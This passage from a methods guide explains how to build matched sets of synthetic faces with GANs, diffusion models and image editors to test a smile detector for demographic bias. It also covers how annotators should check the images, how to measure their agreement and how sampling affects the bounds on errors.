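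Separate prompts suit concepts that the other methods struggle to produce, such as severe pain on an 85-year-old's face. They are a poor choice for measuring flip rates because that requires matched sets.

### Moving through a GAN's latent space

A GAN turns a list of numbers, the *latent vector* $\mathbf{z}$, into an image $G(\mathbf{z})$. A small change to the vector alters the face slightly. The tester has to find which changes make a face look more female or darker-skinned.

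Balakrishnan and colleagues generated 5,000 faces with StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on photographs from the website Flickr, and had people rate each one for gender, skin colour, hair length, smiling and other attributes. For each attribute $j$ they then fitted a linear model that predicts the rating from the vector:

$$s_j(\mathbf{z})=\mathbf{n}_j\cdot\mathbf{z}+b_j$$

Here $\mathbf{n}_j$ is the direction in which the score rises fastest, scaled to length 1, and $s_j=0$ marks the neutral point, such as a face between male and female. The researchers did not use a classifier's labels for this step, because a classifier that labels people as male for having short hair would have introduced the same error into the directions.

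To make a set, they first moved a random face to the neutral point of the attribute they wanted to vary:

$$\mathbf{z}_0=\mathbf{z}-s_j(\mathbf{z})\,\mathbf{n}_j$$

With several attributes, they repeated this for each one in turn until the vector settled, which took fewer than 50 rounds. From $\mathbf{z}_0$ they stepped outwards to produce the versions:

$$\mathbf{z}'=\mathbf{z}_0+\sum_k\frac{c_k}{\mathbf{v}_k\cdot\mathbf{n}_k}\,\mathbf{v}_k$$

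$\mathbf{v}_k$ is the direction of travel for attribute $k$, and $c_k$ is the change in score that the tester wants. The simplest choice is $\mathbf{v}_k=\mathbf{n}_k$, but the fitted directions overlap. When Balakrishnan and colleagues shortened the hair in this way, the faces also became more masculine. They corrected this by *orthogonalisation*, which removes from each direction the part it shares with the others. For two attributes the formula is

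$$\mathbf{v}_1=\mathbf{n}_1-\frac{\mathbf{n}_1\cdot\mathbf{n}_2}{\mathbf{n}_2\cdot\mathbf{n}_2}\,\mathbf{n}_2$$

The new direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ is perpendicular to $\mathbf{n}_2$, so moving along it leaves the second score unchanged. With more attributes, $\mathbf{v}_1$ has to be perpendicular to the directions of all the other attributes.

An invented example with a two-number latent vector shows the effect. Suppose the direction for looking female is $\mathbf{n}_{\text{sex}}=(0.8,\,0.6)$, the direction for smiling is $\mathbf{n}_{\text{smile}}=(0,\,1)$, and both offsets $b$ are zero. A face at $(-2,\,1)$ has a sex score of $-1$, so it looks male, and a smile score of $1$. To make a female version, the tester wants to raise the sex score by 2, to $+1$. The tester moves directly from this face to keep the arithmetic short.

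Moving along $\mathbf{n}_{\text{sex}}$ gives

$$(-2,\,1)+2\,(0.8,\,0.6)=(-0.4,\,2.2)$$

The sex score is now $1$, but the smile score has risen from 1 to 2.2. A detector could find the smile more easily on the female version simply because it is a bigger smile. The two directions have an overlap of $\mathbf{n}_{\text{sex}}\cdot\mathbf{n}_{\text{smile}}=0.6$, so orthogonalisation gives

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{sex}}=(0.8,\,0.6)-0.6\,(0,\,1)=(0.8,\,0)$$

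Since $\mathbf{v}_{\text{sex}}\cdot\mathbf{n}_{\text{sex}}=0.64$, the corrected step is

$$(-2,\,1)+\frac{2}{0.64}\,(0.8,\,0)=(0.5,\,1)$$

The sex score is again $1$, and the smile score is still $1$.

The corrected step is 2.5 units long instead of 2. With an overlap of 0.95, it would be more than three times as long as the uncorrected step. A long step can lead to vectors unlike those used to train the GAN, and GANs tend to work badly on such vectors.

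Orthogonalisation also keeps only the predicted scores constant, and the predictions are imperfect. Facial hair was one of the rated attributes, but male faces still sometimes gained a beard when Balakrishnan and colleagues lengthened the hair. The method doesn't control for attributes that nobody rated, and some darker-skinned faces gained earrings when they were changed to female.

The same formula can control the concept. In the smile test, the tester can treat smiling as an attribute and give it the same positive value of $c$ in all eight cells, then a negative value for the unsmiling versions. Ethnicity is harder because a direction has only two ends and the test has four groups. Balakrishnan and colleagues varied skin colour, which fits on one scale. A tester who needs ethnic groups would have to collect ratings of how Black, White, East Asian or South Asian each face looks and fit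 a direction for each group.

This method is the best choice for graded changes in features such as skin tone and hair length. Most of the cost comes at the start. Five people rated each of the 5,000 faces on eight questions at 1.2 cents an answer, or about $2,400 in total. Once the directions exist, generating another thousand sets costs very little. However, the method cannot produce a concept that the GAN has not learned, and random vectors mostly gave White-looking people because StyleGAN2's training photographs contained so many White faces.

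### Generating a linked set

Diffusion models can also produce matched versions if the tester links the images during generation. Text-guided models such as Stable Diffusion contain *cross-attention* layers, which calculate how strongly each word of the prompt influences each part of the image. These calculations largely determine the layout. A technique called Prompt-to-Prompt copies them from one image to another, so that the word "doctor" shapes the same area in both images while the changed words alter how the doctor looks.

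Howard and colleagues extended this technique from pairs to whole sets. They built each caption from an opening phrase, two attributes and an occupation, as in "A photo of an Asian female doctor". Four opening phrases, 260 occupations, six races, two genders and five physical characteristics (such as old or tattooed) gave them 54,080 captions.

The tester also has to choose how many of the denoising steps the images share attention for. If they share it for too few steps, the images become too dissimilar, and if they share it for too many, the requested change may not appear. The right number varies from case to case, so Howard and colleagues generated every set 100 times, each time sharing attention for a random 10% to 90% of the steps. They discarded most of the resulting 5,408,000 images.

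The first filter used CLIP to reject sets in which an image matched its caption poorly or differed too much from the other images. The second removed sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. The third checked whether CLIP could recognise the requested attributes. A set that varied race and gender passed if CLIP recognised the requested gender in all 12 images and the requested race in at least nine.

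| What varies within a set | Images per set | Sets generated | Sets after first filter | Sets kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | 12 | 104,000 | 13,147 | 7,936 |
| Physical characteristic and gender | 10 | 104,000 | 7,254 | 5,052 |
| Physical characteristic and race | 30 | 104,000 | 958 | 836 |

Howard and colleagues' final dataset has 170,832 captioned images, about 3% of those they generated. They kept only 7.6% of the race-and-gender sets. At that rate, producing 500 complete sets of eight for the smile test would take about 6,550 attempts, or 52,400 images. Howard and colleagues had up to 256 specialised processors to produce their dataset.

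The typical failure is an image that does not show the requested group. Howard and colleagues checked 1,200 race-and-gender images before the third filter and judged 90.8% correct. The generator failed to produce a woman in 12% of the images meant to show Middle Eastern women, compared with 1% to 5% for the other groups. After the third filter, they estimated that 97.5% of images were correct. Images with the same layout could still differ in content. For example, "football player" produced American footballers for White, Black and Latino people and soccer players for the other three groups.

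The CLIP filters are a problem when the test is of CLIP or a detector built on it. They keep only the sets in which CLIP recognised people well, so the remaining faces are unusually easy for the model. The problem doesn't show in the image counts, because the filters discard whole sets and leave every cell with the same number of images. A tester should never filter images with the model under test or a closely related one.

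Howard and colleagues used the images to test six models on image search, with queries such as "a doctor" that mention neither race nor gender. All six returned some groups much more often than others, and the pattern depended on the combination of attributes. CLIP's skew toward one gender was nearly twice as strong among pictures of Indian people as among those of Latinos.

Linked generation makes sense for tests that need many different scenes, such as hundreds of occupations, but so much waste is hard to justify for portraits of one person. It requires a generator whose internal calculations the tester can change, which rules out most commercial services.

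### Editing only the face in a real photograph

An edit can start from a photograph and leave most of it unchanged. In Joo and Kärkkäinen's version of this method, one network learned to encode a face without information about its sex or race, and another learned to rebuild the face from that encoding plus a chosen value for the missing attribute. Current image-editing models follow written instructions, so they don't need this training.

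*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* used one of these editors, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image (also called Nano Banana Pro), to build a dataset named FOCUS. The researchers picked eight photographs for each of six occupations: CEO, doctor, cook, nurse, teacher and lawyer. They used the editor to make ten versions of each photograph, one for each combination of five races and two genders, which gave 480 images. The instructions allowed changes to hair and accessories only where the new face would otherwise look out of place.

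The average difference between the original and edited images was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it, so the edits mostly changed the face. Pasting the edited face into the original photograph, as Joo and Kärkkäinen did, would remove most of the difference outside the face. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, recognised the intended gender in every image of a sample and the intended race in 97.9%.

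Expressions were less stable. The researchers had a model label each face as smiling, neutral or serious, and found that 12.1% of the edited images differed from the most common expression among the versions of the same photograph. When they left out the changed faces, the models' preferences in the question about safety stayed much the same. Such changes matter more in a smile test, because the expression is the concept being tested. If the same share of the 4,000 images changed, 484 might no longer show the intended smile. If the changes fell mostly in one cell, they could easily produce a gap of 7 points.

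Another weakness is that the body stays the same. A female face on a man's shoulders may look odd, and the mismatch may affect a model's predictions. In FOCUS, the gender gap in salary estimates was about a third larger when the new face did not match the original person's gender than when it did. Cropping closely around the face should reduce this problem in a smile test.

Editors can also change skin colour without being asked. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three editors on 84 portraits, with instructions such as showing the person as a cleaner or a wheelchair user. Two AI judges found lighter skin in 62% to 71% of the edited images, depending on the editor. The figure was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for White people. Human raters saw less lightening in a sample of the same images (about 3.2 on a scale where 3 means no change,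 against 3.5 to 3.6 from the AI judges), but they also found significant differences between racial groups. An instruction to add a smile could also lighten skin, which would make the smiling versions of Black faces lighter than the unsmiling ones.

Seo and colleagues reduced such changes by putting a description of the person's skin tone, facial structure, eyes, nose, lips and hair before the editing instruction. With the editor FLUX.2-dev, this lowered the score for unwanted racial change, on a five-point scale, by 1.48 points for portraits of Black people and 0.06 points for portraits of White people. A tester can do the same when adding or removing a smile.

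#### What the FOCUS tests found

FOCUS tested five models that answer questions about images: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, DeepSeek-VL2 and Llama 3.2 90B. In one task, the models saw two versions of the same photograph and chose the person who seemed to earn more, to be better educated, or to be more comfortable to approach for directions. The models mostly picked men for income and women for directions. Gemini favoured one group over the other more than 90% of the time in 79% of the pairings between groups when asked about income, but in only 3% when asked about directions. White men often won the income comparisons, and Black women usually lost them.

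These results are weaker evidence of bias than they appear, because the prompt asked the models to approximate how people in society might judge others, even if those judgements reflected stereotypes. A model that reproduces stereotypes only when instructed to would give the same answers as one that applies them by default.

The other two tasks had no such instruction. When the models estimated a salary bracket from a single image, GPT-5, Gemini, Qwen and Llama gave men higher salaries than women, and mostly gave White people higher salaries than others. DeepSeek gave nearly the same answer for every image, so its small gaps are little evidence of fairness. For education, GPT-5 and Llama favoured women and Qwen favoured men.

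In the last task, the models recommended a salary after reading a short biography and seeing a face, for 24,000 combinations of biography and image. Changing only the face changed the recommended salary, most of all for CEOs. Across all occupations, however, the effect of race was statistically clear for Llama ($p<0.001$), borderline for GPT-5 ($p=0.055$) and not detectable for Gemini ($p=0.47$). Opposite effects in different occupations may have partly cancelled out in this calculation.

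The researchers also repeated the single-image task on 12 of the photographs with a second editor, OpenAI's gpt-5-image. Gaps appeared with both editors, but not always in the same direction. The direction of the gender gap in salary estimates matched between editors for all six occupations with GPT-5, but for only three with Gemini, as expected by chance. With two photographs per occupation this could be noise, but it is a good reason to run part of any test with a second editor.

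A person can't check the answers to these questions by looking at the picture, so FOCUS measures how much a face influences a model's guesses. In a concept test, the measure is how often the model misses something visible. The method of making the images suits both.

For the smile detector, instruction-based editing is the most practical of the four methods. It keeps hair, pose and lighting more consistent than separate prompts do, needs no ratings in advance, and can handle four ethnic groups as easily as two. The tester can generate 500 smiling portraits to use instead of real photographs, then have the editor produce the eight versions of each. This avoids altering real people's faces without their consent.

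### Giving the concept the same strength in every cell

"Smiling" can mean anything from slightly raised lips to open laughter, and a generator may draw it differently for different groups. To make this less likely, the tester describes the visible features, for example "lips closed, corners of the mouth clearly raised, cheeks slightly lifted, eyes open", and uses the same description for every combination of sex and ethnicity.

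Pain researchers have a system for such descriptions. It divides facial expressions into *action units*, which are movements of particular muscles, and a trained person can rate the strength of each. The Prkachin and Solomon Pain Index adds up the units that accompany pain:

$$\text{PSPI}=\text{AU}_4+\max(\text{AU}_6,\text{AU}_7)+\max(\text{AU}_9,\text{AU}_{10})+\text{AU}_{43}$$

The index uses six facial movements: a lowered brow (4), raised cheeks (6), tightened eyelids (7), a wrinkled nose (9), a raised upper lip (10) and closed eyes (43). Closed eyes are rated 0 or 1, and the other movements 0 to 5. The index adds the brow rating, the higher of the cheek and eyelid ratings, the higher of the nose and lip ratings, and the eye closure rating, so its maximum is 16. A face with a brow rating of 3, cheeks 2, eyelids 4, nose 1, lip 2 and open eyes scores $3+4+2+0=9$. Taati and colleagues put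 some of these movements into their prompts. Different combinations can give the same total, so a tester who wants equal expressions should match the individual movements as well as the total.

Software can estimate action units, but it may fail on the group being tested. Taati and colleagues ran the commercial program FaceReader on their images, and it failed to find a face in 29.9% of the pain images of Black people and 3.6% of those of White people. It also failed more often on pain images (12.4%) than on neutral ones (1.2%), so it may miss the strongest expressions. In that case, the average for the remaining Black faces would be too low, and a tester who tried to correct the difference would make Black faces show more pain than the others. Where FaceReader did work, the average index was 6.7 for pain faces and 2.9 for neutral ones. This confirms that the pain images show more pain than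 the neutral ones, but the tester needs human ratings to check whether the pain is equally strong in every ethnic group.

Generating the concept at several strengths also helps, because the gap between groups can depend on strength. Suppose a detector finds 99% of broad smiles on White women and 98% on Black men, but only 80% and 65% of faint ones. A tester who used only broad smiles would miss the 15-point gap on faint ones. In a GAN, the tester can set the strength with $c_{\text{smile}}$. With an editor, it is safer to start from base faces with faint, medium and broad smiles than to ask for a stronger smile in each cell separately.

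A concept can be compared across groups only if the generator can show it without changing the person's apparent sex or ethnicity. A full beard would change the perceived sex of most female faces, so a beard detector is better tested across ethnic groups of men. Howard and colleagues dropped personality traits such as "helpful" because Stable Diffusion could not depict them, and dropped religion because it distinguished religions mainly by changing the person's race.

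### Making versions without the concept

The unsmiling faces used to measure the false-alarm gap should show the same invented people as the smiling ones. In a hypothetical example, the detector's average score rises from 0.10 to 0.80 in one cell when the faces smile, and from 0.30 to 0.80 in another. The smiling images alone would show no difference between the cells, but adding the neutral ones shows that the detector scores resting faces in the second cell as partly smiling and responds less to an actual smile there. Neutral faces also make artefacts easier to notice, because an artefact that raises the score in one cell will often raise it on that cell's neutral faces too.

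It is better to make the smiling and neutral base faces first and then change the sex and ethnicity of each. Every version is then one edit away from its base face, and all the cells start from the same smile or the same neutral expression. If the tester instead renders a smiling face in eight cells and then removes the smile from each version, the eight removals may differ slightly.

The person has to remain recognisable whichever order the tester uses. Taati and colleagues generated a neutral and an expressive portrait of each invented person. The median similarity between the two, measured with a face-recognition model, was 0.72, compared with 0.19 for different people. For photographs of real people, the figures were 0.84 and 0.26. Taati and colleagues had considered making three portraits of each person (neutral, in pain, and with some other expression), but too many of the results did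 not match the prompt or had strange defects.

### Choosing a generator in late 2026

Companies replace image-editing models quickly, so newer versions than those in published tests may be available by December 2026, and the published error rates may not apply to them. FOCUS, which appeared at a conference in July 2026, used a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro Image, with gpt-5-image as the second editor. Seo and colleagues' study from February 2026 used FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit-v1p2 and Qwen-Image-Edit-2511.

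A hosted model may change or disappear during a test, and the tester then can't produce more images in the same way. Seo and colleagues' three editors have open weights, so a tester can keep a copy and use the same version later. With either kind of model, the tester should record the version, the full prompt and, where the tool allows it, the seed.

A small pilot is more informative for choosing an editor than a ranking of image quality. The tester can have each editor make eight versions of each of 20 smiling base faces, which gives 160 images per editor, and have people count the sets in which all eight versions show the right group and the same smile. An editor that makes slightly less attractive portraits but doesn't change the mouth is the better choice for this test.

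## Checking the images by hand, and how many to check

Even a carefully chosen generator may produce some faces that aren't smiling when they should be. If the detector correctly reports no smile on one of these faces, it will appear to have made a mistake. People therefore have to check the images before the tester compares the detector's predictions.

### How missing smiles create a false gap

Suppose a smile detector works equally well on two groups. In both, it finds 90% of smiles and wrongly reports a smile on 5% of unsmiling faces. The generator, however, drew a smile in 98% of one group's images and only 88% of the other's (all invented figures). A tester who assumes that every face is smiling would calculate these detection rates:

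$$0.98\times0.90+0.02\times0.05=0.883$$

$$0.88\times0.90+0.12\times0.05=0.798$$

The result is a gap of 8.5 percentage points between groups that the detector treats identically.

In general, let $c$ be the share of images that show the concept, $h$ the true detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The apparent detection rate is $q=ch+(1-c)f$. If $h$ and $f$ are the same in both groups, the false gap is

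$$q_a-q_b=(c_a-c_b)(h-f)$$

A more accurate detector has a larger $h-f$, so the same faulty images produce a larger false gap.

The best correction is to have people label every image and to count only the faces that they see smiling, which gives 90% in both groups. If people have labelled only a sample, the tester can estimate $c$ from it, measure $f$ on the neutral versions of the faces, and solve for the true rate:

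$$h=\frac{q-(1-c)f}{c}=\frac{0.798-0.12\times0.05}{0.88}=0.90$$

This formula can give wrong rates. If the estimate of 88% comes from 100 images, its margin of error is about 6 points, and the corrected detection rate has nearly the same margin. The formula also assumes that a failed smile looks like a neutral face. If the failures are half-smiles, and the detector reports a smile on 40% of them instead of 5%, the corrected rates are 90.7% and 94.8%, which replaces the original false gap with another in the opposite direction.

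In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) randomly reversed up to 30% of the labels used to test trained models. The data were tables of personal records and a collection of online comments. In every dataset, the errors distorted the models' measured calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) more for the smallest group than for the largest. In one income-prediction task, reversing 10% of the labels changed the calibration error by at least 20%. A synthetic test can avoid small groups by giving every cell the same number of images. But the experiment spread its wrong labels evenly, while a generator's faults may be more common in some cells than in others.

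### What annotators have to judge

The people who check the images, called *annotators*, have five things to judge:

- **The concept.** They rate how strongly the face is smiling, for example from "frown" to "broad smile" on a five-point scale. A yes-or-no question would not reveal that one cell has fainter smiles than another.
- **Perceived sex.** They place the face on a scale with a middle option.
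- **Perceived ethnicity.** They choose from a list that includes groups outside the test and "cannot tell".
- **Realism.** They rate how artificial the image looks.
- **Unintended changes.** They compare each version with its base face and report any other differences.

The question about realism cannot replace the one about changes, because an unwanted change can look natural. For example, Balakrishnan and colleagues did not notice that their generator had added earrings to some faces until after they had collected their ratings, so they could not adjust for the earrings. Asking "What else is different?" in a pilot could reveal such a change before the main check begins.

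For the main check, annotators need a list of the changes to accept. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* lets an edit change nine sex-related features, which the researchers chose from a list of 20 with help from GPT-4o and advice from fairness experts. They also allowed changes in make-up so that annotators would not reject images for that reason alone. Five annotators compared each original photograph with its edited version and marked the pair "correct" or "incorrect", and the researchers kept pairs with at least three "correct" votes. A single label is quick to give, but it does not record whether a rejected pair had the wrong sex, a different smile or a distorted face.

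### Blinding and wording

Annotators should not know which group the tester requested or what the detector answered, since either could influence their judgments. For example, in *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025) showed annotators generated images of nurses, firefighters and chief executives one at a time, in random order and without the prompt. The annotators did not know whether each image came from the original generator or the researchers' modified version. In the smile test, random order also keeps annotators from seeing eight versions of one face in a row and judging each smile against the last.

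Comparing versions requires showing two images together, which reveals what has changed, so it is better to collect ratings of single images first or to give the comparisons to different people. Balakrishnan and colleagues also had annotators judge only one attribute at a time, so that someone rating smiles did not have to think about skin colour.

In the second check in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, five new annotators judged the pairs that had passed. They could see the original photograph's labels, which may have made them more likely to agree with those labels. By majority vote, they judged that the edit had changed the sex correctly in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs. The researchers also reported a single average for whether blond hair, grey hair and smiling had stayed the same, which was 93.75% for LFW. If both hair colours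 had always stayed the same, the figure for smiling would be 81%, so a smile test needs a separate figure for smiling.

The wording of a question can also lead annotators towards an answer. "Is this person still smiling?" suggests that the person was smiling before. A more neutral question is "How would you describe this expression?" For comparisons of skin tone, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) offered neutral choices in *New Job, New Gender?*: the second person's skin was lighter, darker or not significantly different.

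The list of ethnic groups that annotators choose from also matters. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, 19 people identified White, Black and Asian faces correctly 89% to 97% of the time, but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. If annotators in the smile test could choose only Black, White, East Asian or South Asian, many might label a face that looks Middle Eastern to them as South Asian, and the tester would not learn that the face was ambiguous.

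### How many annotators, and how well they agree

If each annotator is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 97.2% of the time and a majority of five is right 99.1% of the time. Extra annotators help much less when people make the same mistake. If most of them read a faint smile on an older face as a grimace, asking nine people instead of five will not correct the label.

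The share of images on which two annotators agree is a poor measure of reliability when nearly every image is fine. Suppose two people check 1,000 images, and each rejects 50 of them for lacking a smile. Only ten images are on both lists. They agree on 920 images, or 92%, yet they disagree about most of the images that either of them rejected. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

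$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both people rejected 5% of images at random, which is $0.95^2+0.05^2=0.905$. Kappa is therefore $(0.92-0.905)/(1-0.905)=0.16$, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. *GANDiff FR* (2025), a paper on generating faces to test face recognition, reports 89% consistency among the people who checked its images. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many images they rejected.

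*Krippendorff's alpha* works similarly, but it can handle more than two annotators, missing answers and rating scales. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, used it when people compared pairs of generated group pictures. Alpha was 0.73 when people judged which picture showed more diverse people, but only 0.43 to 0.44 when they judged which matched the prompt better and which they preferred. The difference is unsurprising, because preference is largely a matter of taste. In a smile test, a low alpha for "Is the face smiling?" would suggest that the smiles are ambiguous or the question is unclear, and the tester should find out which before collecting thousands more answers.

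The tester should also keep each annotator's individual answers, because a consensus label alone does not show which images were difficult. Wang and colleagues' five annotators worked separately and then discussed their differences until they agreed, which may have corrected careless mistakes.

### The annotators' own groups

People are better at identifying faces from their own demographic group than from others. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) list this as a limitation of *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, because they could not ensure that their annotators came from different regions of the world. They saw no demographic bias in the distribution of answers, but this is only partly reassuring because annotators from similar backgrounds might make the same mistakes.

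Liang and colleagues' annotators judged whether two images showed the same person, and people may not have the same difficulty recognising smiles on faces from other groups. If they do, the make-up of the panel can create a gap between groups in the share of smiles recognised. Suppose annotators recognise a faint smile on 92% of faces from their own group and 84% of faces from another (invented figures). A panel that is 80% White and 20% Black would recognise 90.4% of the smiles on White faces and 85.6% of those on Black faces. With equal numbers of White and Black annotators, both figures would be 88%.

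In the smile test, the tester should recruit male and female annotators from each of the four ethnic groups and record each annotator's group. The tester can then check whether, for example, South Asian annotators see more smiles on South Asian faces than other annotators do. If so, the tester can report the detector's gap separately for each group of annotators.

### What published checks involved

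Balakrishnan and colleagues had people rate 13,000 images for eight attributes: gender, skin colour, age, hair length, facial hair, make-up, smiling and how fake the image looked. They collected five ratings per attribute for each image, or 520,000 in total, which took about ten hours and cost about $6,240 at 1.2 cents each. They used 5,000 of the images to find the directions in the generator's latent space. The other 8,000 were the test images, in 1,000 matched sets of eight.

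The researchers then removed any test image with an average rating of "likely fake" or worse, and any with an ambiguous gender, skin colour or hair length. This left 5,713 images, or 71%. Ambiguous images are not necessarily faulty, but including them would have made the comparison between groups less clear.

Liang and colleagues collected even more answers, about 555,000, to test face recognition. Of these, 432,000 were judgements of whether two images showed the same person, nine for each of 48,000 pairs. To limit the influence of careless answers, they dropped the two highest and two lowest scores for each pair and averaged the other five. They also whited out everything except the head so the background could not affect the annotators.

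The remaining 123,000 answers were about single faces. Annotators could rate skin type, gender, expression, age and "uncanniness", or how fake the face looked. At nine ratings per combination of face and property, these answers cover about 13,700 combinations. Five properties for each of the 10,200 faces make 51,000 combinations, so the check covered just over a quarter of them.

Liang and colleagues removed under 3% of their pairs for looking unrealistic, far less than the 29% of images that Balakrishnan and colleagues removed. But one annotator had already cut the original 1,000 base faces to 300, looking for realistic images of the intended race and gender, and an algorithm had then chosen 100 that differed in shape. The dataset therefore depended heavily on one person's perception, because the hundreds of thousands of answers collected later covered only faces that this person had kept.

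*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) studied gender stereotypes in generated pictures of people at work. DeepFace, an automatic face-analysis tool, labelled all 8,100 images, and one of the researchers checked only 50 of them.

| Study | Images or pairs checked | Properties judged | Answers per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | 13,000 images | eight | five |
| Liang and colleagues, single faces | up to 10,200 images | up to five | nine |
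| Liang and colleagues, pairs | 48,000 pairs | same person or not | nine |
| *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* | 1,352 pairs, then the 374 that passed | one verdict, then four | five |
| Kupssinskü and colleagues | 1,200 images | gender, ethnicity, age | two |
| *Newer Is Not Fairer* | 50 of 8,100 images | gender | one |

A full check of the smile test is affordable. If five annotators answer five questions about each of the 4,000 images, that makes 100,000 answers, which would cost $1,200 at 1.2 cents each. At that price, Balakrishnan and colleagues' annotators earned $10 to $15 an hour, so the work would take roughly 80 to 120 hours. The same hours would cost about $1,400 to $2,200 at $18 an hour, the rate annotators were paid in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*. Comparing two images takes longer than rating one, so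 the cost would be somewhat higher, and adding the neutral versions would double the total.

### How much a partial check can rule out

A tester who cannot check everything should report how many images annotators checked, from which cells, and for which properties. "Annotators checked 480 of 4,000 images, 60 in each of the eight cells, for smiling and perceived sex" is much more informative than "we manually verified the images". From the first version, readers can see, for instance, that nobody checked perceived ethnicity.

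Finding no faults in a small sample does not show that faults are rare. If a share $u$ of a cell's images is faulty, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen images are all sound is $(1-u)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest fault rate that the sample cannot rule out, known as the 95% upper bound:

$$u=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

With 20 sound images the bound is about 14%, and with 60 it is about 5%. For larger samples, the bound is approximately $3/n$.

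The formula for the false gap gives the effect of these bounds on the test. Suppose the fault is a missing smile, and the detector again has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. Suppose also that one cell has no such faults and another has as many as its sample allows.

| Images checked per cell, all sound | Images checked in eight cells | Fault rate still possible | False gap still possible |
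|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 160 | 13.9% | 11.8 points |
| 60 | 480 | 4.9% | 4.1 points |
| 126 | 1,008 | 2.3% | 2.0 points |

With 20 images per cell, missing smiles could still account for an entire 7-point gap. Checking 60 images per cell would rule that out, but would be too few to support a claim about a 3-point gap. These bounds apply to one cell at a time. To be 95% confident that no cell has a fault rate above 5%, the tester would need to check 99 images in each cell and find no faults.

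The bounds rise quickly once faults appear. If 3 of 60 images have faults, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 12%. It then makes more sense to check the whole cell than to keep estimating.

### Which images to check

A random sample from the whole test is the simplest choice, but it may include few images from each cell. Sixty images from the smile test would include only seven or eight per cell on average, and finding no faults in seven images still leaves a fault rate of up to 35% possible. Drawing the same number from every cell avoids this.

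The check in *Newer Is Not Fairer* was a random sample of this kind. DeepFace's answer matched one researcher's for 48 of the 50 images, or 96%, so its true accuracy across all the images could be anywhere from about 86% to 99%. The study covered at least 80 combinations of occupation and generator, so the sample missed many of them. The researchers acknowledged that the sample was small and that a single reviewer gives no measure of agreement between reviewers. They argued that only implausibly large and consistent errors could explain their main result, that DeepFace classified 76.4% of the people as men. This is a good argument for a result so far from 50%, but it would not support a gap of a few percentage points between two cells.

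A researcher might also check only the images on which the detector missed the smile, since those are the surprising ones. This would work quite well in the example at the beginning, because the detector rarely reports a smile on an unsmiling face. Nearly all the unsmiling faces are therefore among its apparent misses, and removing them brings both groups to about 90%.

This shortcut fails when a fault does not affect the detector's answer. Suppose the detector finds 70% of faint smiles in each of two cells of 500 images. In one cell, observers judge that 100 images show a different ethnic group from the one requested, although the smiles are fine. The detector finds the smile in 70 of these and misses it in 30. A tester who checks only the misses removes the 30 and keeps the 70, so the cell's detection rate rises to 350 out of 470, or 74.5%. The other cell stays at 70%. The cell with more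 faulty images now appears to do better, though a full check would have left it at 280 out of 400, or 70%. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*, which arises when the result of the test under study affects whether a patient gets the definitive test.

The tester can still concentrate on the misses if annotators also check a random sample of the images in which the detector found a smile. If they check every miss and one in ten of the detected smiles, each detected smile they check counts ten times. In the example, they would check 35 of the 350 detected smiles and find about seven with the wrong apparent ethnicity, which the tester would count as 70.

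Choosing which images to check based on a tool's answers can affect its apparent accuracy, as Wang and colleagues' check of their program, BiasPainter, shows. BiasPainter measures whether image editors change a person's sex, age or skin tone when asked for something unrelated, such as making the person a lawyer. For each attribute, annotators judged 50 pairs of photographs in which the program had found a change, 25 in each direction, and 50 in which it had found none. The program's results matched the annotators' judgments 90.8% of the time. For age and skin tone, however, the sample left out pairs with middling scores, where mistakes are most likely. The even split between pairs with and without a detected change also may not match how often changes occur in the full set, so 90.8% does not measure the program's accuracy on that set.

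### Automatic checks

Classifiers can label every image within minutes, but their accuracy varies by group. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* tested FairFace, which estimates race, gender and age from a face, on photographs of real people. It was correct for 97% of them on gender and 90% on race. It did much worse on Latino and Indian faces, so the researchers grouped these with Middle Eastern faces as "Others". A tester with a South Asian cell cannot use that category to confirm that the faces look South Asian, and would need human judgements most for that cell.

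Some studies test classifiers on generated images by treating the prompt as the correct answer. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön generated groups of people who were all meant to have the same race and gender, such as "a group of three Black women". They then compared the requested attributes with the output of three classifiers on 1,832 faces:

| Classifier | Matches the requested race | Matches the requested gender |
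|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 95.7% | 99.7% |
| CLIP | 95.3% | 99.9% |
| DeepFace | 87.7% | 92.7% |

They describe these requested attributes as known-correct labels, but the prompt shows only what they asked for. If the generator drew the wrong group in 5% of images, a perfect classifier would score 95%. If the generator and the classifier shared a stereotype, such as treating long hair as female, a poor classifier could score close to 100%. CLIP's results are especially hard to interpret because both generators use CLIP to process the prompt. The three classifiers agreed closely (alpha was 0.94 for both race and gender), but they could still share errors.

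Accuracy can be very different when it is measured against human judgement. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a CLIP-based check of race was only 40% accurate according to human evaluation. The two studies used different images, so how they defined a correct answer does not explain the whole difference, but accuracy measured against prompts cannot replace accuracy measured against human observers.

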